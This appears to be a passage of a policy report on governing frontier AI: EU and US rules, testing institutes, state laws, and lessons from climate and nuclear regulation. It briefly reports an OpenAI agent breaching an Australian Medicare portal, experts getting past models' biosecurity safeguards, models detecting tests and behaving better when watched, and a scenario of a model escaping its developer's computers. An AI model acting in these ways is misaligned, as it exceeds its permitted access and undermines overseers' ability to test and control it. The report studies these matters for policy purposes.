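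Collingridge's dilemma fits the frontier rules better. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and so has extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common rule of thumb puts this number at six times the number of adjustable values the model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments it learns from. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after the EU published the Act. The model used 37 billion values and 14.8 trillion fragments, so training took about

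6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the computation that the EU's AI Act sets as its threshold for systemic risk, yet it competed with leading American models. The drafters had allowed for this kind of mistake by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and change the threshold without a new law.

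The EU's AI Act might have been worse if it had passed sooner. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so if the EU had passed it within a year, the law would have lacked one when ChatGPT appeared.

### American federal policy

The United States has changed direction more sharply than the EU. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. He had promised this in his campaign, so the government's goals had changed with the president, much as they had on the social cost of carbon.

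The next reversal happened under the same president. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. Officials then drafted an order that would reportedly have asked developers to share such models with the government up to 90 days before release. The White House withdrew the draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

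The order Trump signed on 2 June shortened the review to at most 30 days. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, describes the order as a voluntary framework for checking models for cyber and other national-security risks. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

#### The action against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew the models from everyone (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

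The government acted through a secret letter sent without warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses whether export law covers access to an AI model from abroad. Export controls traditionally applied to goods and technical information that leave the country, and it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's question.

The motive is also disputed. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the view that the action was an overreaction at best and a vendetta at worst. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it had been fighting Anthropic over defence work since February. But Mythos did pose a new danger. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,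 though very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

#### Licensing in practice

Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light". The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After what happened to Anthropic, companies are unlikely to treat such requests as optional.

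*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, noted that the administration had reportedly finished its framework in August but had not published it. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

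A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) had welcomed the June order because it did not require a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that the review could still become a form of gatekeeping, according to ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*.

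The American arrangement lacks the published standard, deadline and appeal process that a licensing system normally has. It has a reviewer and, since June, a credible threat, but companies outside the talks can't see what standard they must meet. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Some people in the industry now wish for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

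Some of this resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. A government may sincerely promise not to control new models but will find the promise hard to keep once an alarming model appears. Companies can foresee this and will discount the promise. A published rule stating when the government would step in would have made the June action more predictable, even if the rule allowed the same action.

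### Government testing bodies

A government that reviews models needs people who can test them. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. That year it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million. The United States opened its own institute at about the same time, inside the government's standards agency, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and it had at most a few dozen staff. At the revenue Todd reports for July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in the equivalent of the British institute's budget in about eight hours and the American institute's in less than an hour.

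Small government teams can still produce useful findings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared how long the institute's experts needed to find a general method of getting past the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The time rose from about ten minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. The safeguards had improved a great deal, but the experts got past them in both models.

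Governments have mostly relied on developers' agreement for access to frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major models before and after release, and the two governments' institutes then tested some models together. But both institutes began without legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, similarly criticizes the June order for leaving participation voluntary, though she thinks it contains the basic structure for workable oversight.

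A company may let an outside assessor examine its work but not let it publish all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable fear, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed. But a legislator can't check the conclusion from the public report.

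#### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

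The harm was small, but the delay shows how much governments depend on companies for information. The Environment Agency can read its own tide gauges on the Thames, whereas the records of what an AI agent did are mostly on its developer's computers. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, the government could have learned of it months earlier had the company been required to report it. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, a reporting requirement would have achieved little without better monitoring inside the company. The portal's operators also failed to raise the alarm, though they might have done so if government security had been better.

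In December 2025, Australia decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of introducing mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. A small breach that became public three months late later gave the government a reason to reconsider.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrow commitment that clearly served both countries' interests.

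The 2026 talks covered more but settled little in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

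US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government announced a limit on training or releasing models, or a way to check whether the other was complying.

An incident channel could still help officials find out whether a break-in at a hospital network by an AI agent from the other country was an attack or an accident before they responded. But it would not remove the incentive to race. If each country expects the other to release a powerful model anyway, each may see a review at home as only a delay. The White House reportedly withdrew its 90-day draft for this reason, so the coordination problem weakened an American rule without any action by China.

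Some domestic action went ahead despite competition. The June order and the controls on Anthropic came months before the September summit. Governments sometimes act for their own reasons without waiting for others, as Aklin and Mildenberger argued about climate policy.

### Quick action, state laws and the case for waiting

The law did not lag behind the technology in the action against Anthropic, so the pacing problem describes that case poorly. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, Commerce sent its directive three days after Fable 5's launch and ten days after the presidential order. Italy's data-protection authority also moved quickly, restricting ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and control over their data.

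Both governments acted quickly largely because they relied on existing powers, but those powers did not always fit the problem. The Commerce Department, for example, wanted to control foreign access and ended up cutting off Americans as well.

American states have passed new laws more slowly, though still faster than Congress. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors and make sure the models could be shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by cost and size and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees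 who raise concerns.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. The White House opposes both laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Supporters of waiting can point to DeepSeek's V3, which appeared three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, so the bill would have missed a major release. Waiting also let California drop requirements that many developers considered unworkable.

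But waiting did not solve the problem that Newsom had identified. SB 53 still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about thirty times as many as V3 needed. The law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, which may help if legislators follow the advice. The year of delay was useful mainly because the state spent it gathering evidence. Congress had more time than California but had still not passed a general law on frontier AI by December 2026.

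SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. When a developer loses control of a model, the law generally requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one in Australia would probably not qualify.

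## Whether lessons from climate and energy policy apply to AI

Legislatures, ministries and United Nations bodies have spent decades on climate change, and many now have to deal with AI as well. Some writers think the climate experience can guide them. Others point to nuclear power as a warning, saying governments regulated it so heavily that people burned dirtier fuels instead.

The argument for using the climate experience has four steps:

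- Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
- Governments should pay to reduce the chance of such a catastrophe even if experts can't agree on how likely it is.
- The institutions that must act on AI have the same weaknesses that they showed on climate change.
- Policies that worked or failed for climate and energy therefore show what to try or avoid with AI.

### Insurance against catastrophe

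Resources, the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, published a version of this argument in 2026, based on Martin Weitzman's "Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon" (2014). Weitzman argued that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify a strong climate policy. The article applies this to AI, though its author admits not knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

People reason in much the same way when they insure a house against fire. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country 1,000 units, and a safety rule that costs 2 units would halve the chance of it. The rule is worth having if the chance without it is above 0.4 per cent, so people with very different estimates of the danger could agree on it. But if the rule removes only a hundredth of the danger, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. A homeowner knows what the insurer will pay, whereas a legislature has little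 idea how much a rule on AI would reduce the danger, partly because developers in other countries may carry on.

A long delay to AI might also do great harm, for example by holding back new medicines, whereas few people think cutting emissions could itself be a catastrophe. Weitzman's reasoning is therefore a good argument for precautions with few downsides, such as testing models and reporting incidents, but a weaker one for stopping development.

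The evidence for the danger is also thinner than for climate change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) follows an international scientific review in separating risks with established evidence, such as scams and biased output, from those with growing but unclear evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control. It points out that people can predict the harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. However, that prediction relies on a well-tested theory of nuclear fission, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a larger AI model will do.

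The other three lessons in Resources do not depend on a catastrophe. One is that developers should consult the people who live near a large project and offer them real benefits. This lesson applies to AI almost unchanged, because a data centre is a large building that needs land and power, and its neighbours have the same concerns as people who live near a wind farm. By one count, local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of possible investment in American data centres.

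Another lesson is to tax AI profits and put the money into a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska did with oil revenue. But an AI company can move some of its computing abroad, which an oil company can't do with Norway's oil fields. The last lesson is to prepare for job losses with measures such as wage insurance, which researchers proposed for coal and oil workers. According to the article, many good energy and climate policies of this kind have still not been used, so there is little experience of how they would work.

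### What companies know about their own products

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report for Governor Newsom after he vetoed California's first frontier AI bill. One of their case studies is the oil industry. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 an engineer told the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that promoted more fossil fuel use and played down the risk.

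ExxonMobil's own scientists also forecast global warming well. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that 63 to 83 per cent of the company's projections matched the warming that followed. Bommasani and colleagues slightly misreport this finding, saying the projections were 63 to 83 per cent accurate. They conclude that independent assessment of the industry's research could have helped governments act sooner.

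Disclosing Exxon's climate research earlier might not have helped much, because academic scientists were reaching similar results at the time. In 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences publicly estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists kept roughly that range for the next forty years. Governments had the main facts without seeing Exxon's files. The oil industry probably did more damage by encouraging doubt about public research than by hiding its own.

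The lesson is stronger for AI than for oil. A university could build a climate model without Exxon's help, but outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. This matters even if the developer is honest, and Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of having the oil industry's motives. California's 2025 law follows much of their advice but does not require developers to hire outside assessors.

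### Similar institutions

Schiff (2026) compares AI policy with the rules for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*. He finds that international AI policy is closest to the climate regime, because both have broad shared goals, let each country set its own rules and have little enforcement. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

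Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, warns that because UN talks on AI work by consensus, they may produce only what the least willing country will accept. It adds that American withdrawals from climate accords and other agreements have weakened the bodies that might govern AI. The lesson from climate policy that countries are hard to coordinate therefore applies well to AI.

Governments chose weak enforcement for the climate treaties, but they could choose stronger enforcement for a treaty on AI. In aviation, more than 190 countries follow common safety standards, and international auditors check how well national authorities enforce them. If a country ignores the standards, other countries may bar its airlines from landing.

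Schiff also suggests that precedent may be less useful for governing AI than for governing other technologies, because AI changes so quickly. This is compatible with his comparison to the climate regime, since similar institutions can face very different problems.

### Where the problems differ

The most obvious difference is that AI changes much faster. London reviews its flood plan every ten years, which would be far too infrequent for AI. A legislature that needs 18 months to pass a rule and bring it into force might want it ready when AI models can complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks models can complete would double five times in those 18 months. The legislature would therefore have to start when models can complete tasks of about 31 hours, only slightly longer than they can manage now. On the earlier, slower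 trend, it could have waited until about 170 hours.

The shorter timescale of AI risk also has an advantage for governance. *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025) compares climate change and AI risk on eight attributes, including scientific certainty and cost. Ojanen suggests that climate change may be harder to govern because it involves a clearer conflict between generations. People who accept slower AI development today could benefit from it themselves within a few years, so governments have less need to maintain the same policy for decades.

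The number of actors involved also matters. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of frontier AI developers and suggests that AI may be easier to control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as having more diverse actors than climate change. Each description is reasonable at a different stage. Few companies can train a frontier model, but once a company releases one for anyone to download, its users are as hard to supervise as drivers are in efforts to cut emissions.

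AI has few developers, which makes it resemble the ozone problem, where a few dozen companies made the harmful chemicals. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to scientific consensus and available substitutes. AI developers have no safe substitute to sell, and experts still disagree about the danger.

AI regulators also have nothing like carbon dioxide to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, but DeepSeek's V3 showed that a model trained with relatively little can be very capable. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation after training, which a limit on training computation does not cover.

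A trigger based on AI test results is less reliable than one based on a tide gauge, for two reasons. First, Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model might behave better in a test than in use. Sea level is not affected by being measured. Second, people can misuse AI deliberately and change their methods when a regulator blocks one, while few people burn coal in order to warm the planet.

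The benefits of fossil fuels and AI differ less than *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests. The paper argues that it is harder to win support for restraining AI because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. But coal and oil gave people heat, light and transport long before anyone noticed global warming, and those benefits are the main reason cutting emissions has been so hard.

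### Whether the comparison gives usable advice

A common complaint is that comparing AI with climate change produces pessimism and little practical advice, and some of the work does deserve this criticism. Stilinovic (2025), in *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*, recommends combining public oversight with self-regulation, cooperating internationally and accepting that AI development will continue. None of these recommendations depends on the comparison with climate change. *From Science to Politics* (2026), a Chinese study, proposes an international AI body and a global agreement modeled on climate governance, but does not add the binding penalties that climate governance lacks.

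*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners presented 1.5°C of warming as a sharp threshold, which the science did not support, and then had to explain why passing it did not mean defeat. On this view, people who argue about the date of "artificial general intelligence" may be making the same mistake, and would do better to look for robust policies, meaning preparations that help whichever forecast is right.

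The same author regrets that climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender. For AI, adaptation could mean strengthening hospitals' computer systems or screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a dangerous model does less harm once people have it. Adaptation is useful because it works even if governments fail to control developers. But, like Wildavsky's resilience, it can't help with a disaster that leaves no survivors.

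*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes the climate movement more hopefully, as one that patiently built organisations and relationships that later made stronger policies possible. Whether AI campaigners have time to do the same depends on the forecasts that experts dispute.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found that the comparison often helped even where the technologies differed. For example, inspectors can track uranium, which is radioactive, but AI chips are not radioactive and people can copy a trained model. Writers who started with nuclear inspections therefore learned what an AI treaty would have to do differently. However, Hatz included only works that used the nuclear comparison, so their writers were likely to find it useful.

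### Was nuclear power over-regulated?

People who oppose strict AI rules often say that regulation made nuclear reactors too expensive, so countries burned more coal and gas, and the pollution killed far more people than reactors would have. They fear that AI rules will do similar harm by delaying a valuable technology.

Coal and gas were more dangerous than nuclear power. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in the *Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at these rates replacing it with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 24. Modern coal plants with good filters do less harm.

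#### Why reactors became expensive

American reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much, adjusted for inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. Regulators contributed to the increase by demanding changes during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose.

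Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in "Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design" (2020) that more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. These figures do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management, because new rules can also create work for supervisors.

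Costs also varied between reactors under the same American rules. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites a government finding that reactors cost 35 per cent less when the owner managed construction instead of hiring another firm. It also cites an estimate that costs fell by 7 per cent each time the firm designing the parts of the plant outside the reactor doubled its experience. At that rate, a firm's eighth plant would cost about 20 per cent less than its first. Owners who managed their own projects may have been more capable, but the variation is hard to explain by regulation alone.

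*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) shows that the construction costs of coal plants fell for a long time and then began rising around 1970. Coal plants had no radiation rules, so some of the causes, such as falling productivity in construction, probably affected both coal and nuclear plants. But new pollution rules also made coal plants more expensive, so the comparison is imperfect.

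The best recent support for the over-regulation claim comes from Britain. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls the country the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The taskforce's interim report, as quoted by World Nuclear News, blamed complex regulation for long delays and high costs, "often for marginal benefit". The UK government accepted all 47 of the final recommendations in principle, but its announcement says regulation "contributed to" Britain's relative decline, a much weaker claim than that regulation killed the industry.

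Other experts defend the current safety rules. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, dispute the arguments against two common principles of radiation safety: that any dose carries some risk, and that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. They argue that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to supply AI companies with electricity.

#### What the deaths show

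Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closure of reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The estimate is evidence against banning a technology, but not against regulating it strictly, because German politicians chose to close working reactors.

Edson Severnini examined a closer case in a 2017 study. After safety inspections in the 1980s, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants, and coal plants replaced almost all of their output. Pollution rose, and babies in the most affected places weighed less at birth. A regulator's caution can therefore do harm. But the inspectors had found real safety problems, so keeping the reactors running would have carried a risk that the study did not measure.

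AI regulators can learn from this to count the harm caused by delay as well as the harm prevented. That will be harder for AI than for reactors, because the harm from coal was well known, but nobody knows what discoveries a delayed AI model would have led to. Lax safety can also destroy an industry, as Germany's reaction to Fukushima showed. No frontier AI law yet resembles reactor licensing, where a company may spend years proving that its design is safe.

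Early rules can also address the wrong danger. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), authorities worried that passengers on early steam trains would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the danger of exploding boilers. It took an 1852 law on boilers to make steamboats safer in the United States.

### Can AI help the institutions that regulate it?

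AI differs from coal power in that officials can use the technology itself to help regulate it. They can use AI to analyse evidence, watch for hazards and draft rules, which could ease the capacity limit and some of the knowledge limit.

Flood forecasting is a promising example. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2024 that, for rivers without gauges, their AI model predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system estimated them on the day. That gives officials more time to evacuate people. Because the model learned from past floods, officials can't use it to predict how high the sea will be in 2090.

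AI can also read large numbers of documents. In 2025 the Scottish government tried a British tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials. The evidence from general office work is more mixed. About 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that it made staff more productive. These trials used models much weaker than today's, so they probably understate what officials could now do with AI.

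In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report, prepared with AI, that contained invented references. Newer models make fewer such errors, but officials still need to be able to judge the analysis to tell when it is wrong.

Better models can't analyse records that an agency doesn't have. Yarime argues in *Data Governance for Artificial Intelligence in Addressing Climate Change* that problems with collecting, managing and using data are the main reason AI has not yet fulfilled its promise for climate work. An AI regulator has the same difficulty when a developer holds the records of what its models did.

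Guerra and Khlaaf object to using generative AI to license reactors because they say it oversimplifies the process and creates safety and security risks. Engineers often find faults in a design while writing the argument for its safety. If a model writes the argument for them, they may finish sooner but miss the faults.

Faster drafting would still be valuable for rules on AI itself. If it cut the legislature's 18 months to 13, officials could start five months later, when models could manage tasks of about 80 hours instead of 31. Most of the remaining time would be spent on consultation, negotiation and votes, which AI can shorten only if people agree to deliberate less.

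Companies and campaigners can use the same AI tools as government agencies. In 2025 a British service began selling AI-written objections to planning applications, and planners feared that it would slow decisions. If a lobbyist can produce a thousand detailed comments in an afternoon, the extra volume may cancel out the time an agency saves by reading comments with AI.

An agency may also come to depend on a company it regulates. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, any regulator relying on them would have lost access. Governments could reduce this risk by running downloadable models on their own computers, but these are usually less capable than the frontier models that regulators would need to assess.

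## Proposals for governing AI under these limits

Several writers have proposed ways to govern frontier AI before experts agree on how dangerous it is. They disagree mainly about how much a government should do now instead of waiting until it knows more.

### Build capacity now and regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid strict rules for the moment and to spend heavily on being ready to make good ones. Their plan rests on four assumptions:

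- There is a real possibility that, within ten years, someone will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

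Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. They think that if it is right, governments should start by gathering information. Companies would report sensitive test results to a federal agency in confidence and publish the rest, and auditors would later check the companies' statements. The law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger, even if their employer had broken no law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small American testing body, a legal basis and more money. The government would also hire more experts than it needs today and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.

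These measures mainly address the capacity limit. They are also fairly robust, because a government would have lost only money if it prepared for transformative AI and none arrived.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on a measure that might help. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit justifies it, because so much is at stake. But the justification also depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a programme has a 5 per cent chance of making it less likely by one in a million. The programme's expected benefit is $5 million, so a government should not pay $10 million for it. Most of their recommendations are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

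#### Whether capacity needs a mandate

An agency can do some of this without a new law. It can test the models that companies offer it, hire within its budget, and require good security from companies that want federal contracts. But it can't make a company hand over information.

The Biden administration tried to require such reports under a 1950 law on defence production. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the use of the defence law. The government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

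A duty enacted by Congress would last longer, but Winter and Bullock note that Congress rarely acts. In 2023 it passed only 27 bills that became law. They say nobody seriously expected a Senate bill for a federal testing programme to pass. Their plan is more realistic than a ban on frontier AI, but its most useful parts still depend on Congress, the institution that has been least able to act.

Legislators may also have political reasons to make a law less flexible. Winter and Bullock want agencies to define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature. Early drafts of SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a definition that was easier for officials to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed $100 million threshold to reassure small companies that the bill would never apply to them.

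#### Whether waiting keeps options open

Winter and Bullock want to delay strict rules partly because rules are hard to undo. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But Collingridge's dilemma applies to the technology as well as the rules. Businesses come to depend on AI systems, and once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no government can recall it.

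Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and that a strict rule would cost 20 units and prevent all the harm. A government can impose the rule now or wait two years to find out whether the rule is necessary.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | 20 |
| Wait, if a late rule would still cost 20 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Wait, if a late rule would cost 60 and the system would do 20 of harm first | 0.3 × 80 = 24 |

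Waiting leads to smaller losses as long as the late rule and the earlier harm would together cause losses of less than about 67 units. Nobody can estimate that total well for AI. Better testing and reporting would help in either case, because officials would discover the danger sooner.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and they recommend rules that take effect when a stated condition is met. But they do not say which observation should lead governments to move beyond preparation. Without such a trigger, a government can always say that it is still preparing. In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policies to keep options open had once been all that seemed possible but were no longer enough. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that such policies would leave largely unregulated.

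Other critics worry that a government with more capacity will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly provide information and staff, which are hard to abuse. They left wider emergency powers out of their plan because they thought the government was already misusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic over defence work. Two months later, the Commerce Department used existing export controls against Anthropic. This supported their reply, because keeping the government's testing body small had not prevented drastic action.

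### Acting early on incomplete evidence

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, worry more about acting too late. They describe AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small fault can spread. For example, thousands of products may run on the same model, so a flaw in it can appear in all of them at once. They compare this to a power cut that brings down the internet, where the loss of the internet then causes more power cuts.

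Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale. Officials could not check millions of AI agents by hand, so they might need automated oversight despite its risks. The researchers also want regulators to accept weaker evidence when a failure could spread quickly. For example, if experts trying to make a model misbehave find a dangerous ability halfway through testing, a regulator might tighten a safety standard without waiting for the final results.

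The usual objection to such precaution is that it gives up a technology's benefits to avoid harm that may never happen. Kolt and colleagues answer that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the cost of early action only adds up. Suppose a fault in a popular AI agent would do 1 unit of damage in its first week, and the damage would double each week after that. A safeguard that would stop it costs 10 units a week, and regulators must decide whether to require it before they know if the fault exists.

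| Weeks until the evidence is complete | Damage by then if the fault exists | Cost of the safeguard by then | Chance of a fault that justifies acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 40 | None |
| 8 | 255 | 80 | Above 31% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 120 | Above 3% |

If the damage stayed at 1 unit a week, the safeguard would never be worthwhile. The reply therefore works only if regulators have some reason to think the harm will spread, and Kolt and colleagues say researchers still have to work this out for particular uses of AI. A technology's benefits can multiply too. If each week's delay to a new medical tool also slowed the discoveries that would follow from it, early action could sacrifice much more than the table suggests.

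Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as regulators learn. All four sets of rules they examined, from the EU, China and the United States, could be changed, but none stated what information would lead to a change. They think this omission may be an advantage, since nobody can list every possible surprise in advance.

Kolt and colleagues' approach uses an open-ended standard, whereas London's flood plan uses a fixed list of indicators. An open-ended standard is better for unexpected dangers, but it lets a regulator do nothing for years or intervene without warning. The approach helps with the timing limit but does little to keep successive governments to a consistent policy.

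### A registry of response plans

AI companies have put some triggers in their own safety policies, which require stronger safeguards before release if a model passes a certain level of ability. Mengesha (2026) objects in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little on how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed.

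Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them. Each plan would state what would make them act, what they would do, and what staff and money they had set aside. The public could read the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations involved might see the plans.

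The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a developer might expect a cloud company to shut down an escaped model within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. The two companies could settle this during a drill, before an emergency.

Mengesha gives several reasons why companies rarely make such plans by themselves:

- The company bears the cost of preparing and of interrupting its business, while most of the benefit goes to others.
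- A vague policy leaves more room to bargain with regulators and react to competitors.
- A trigger is hard to set, because false alarms make people ignore it and a trigger that is too high lets harm build up.

Some existing conditions allow weaker protection. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

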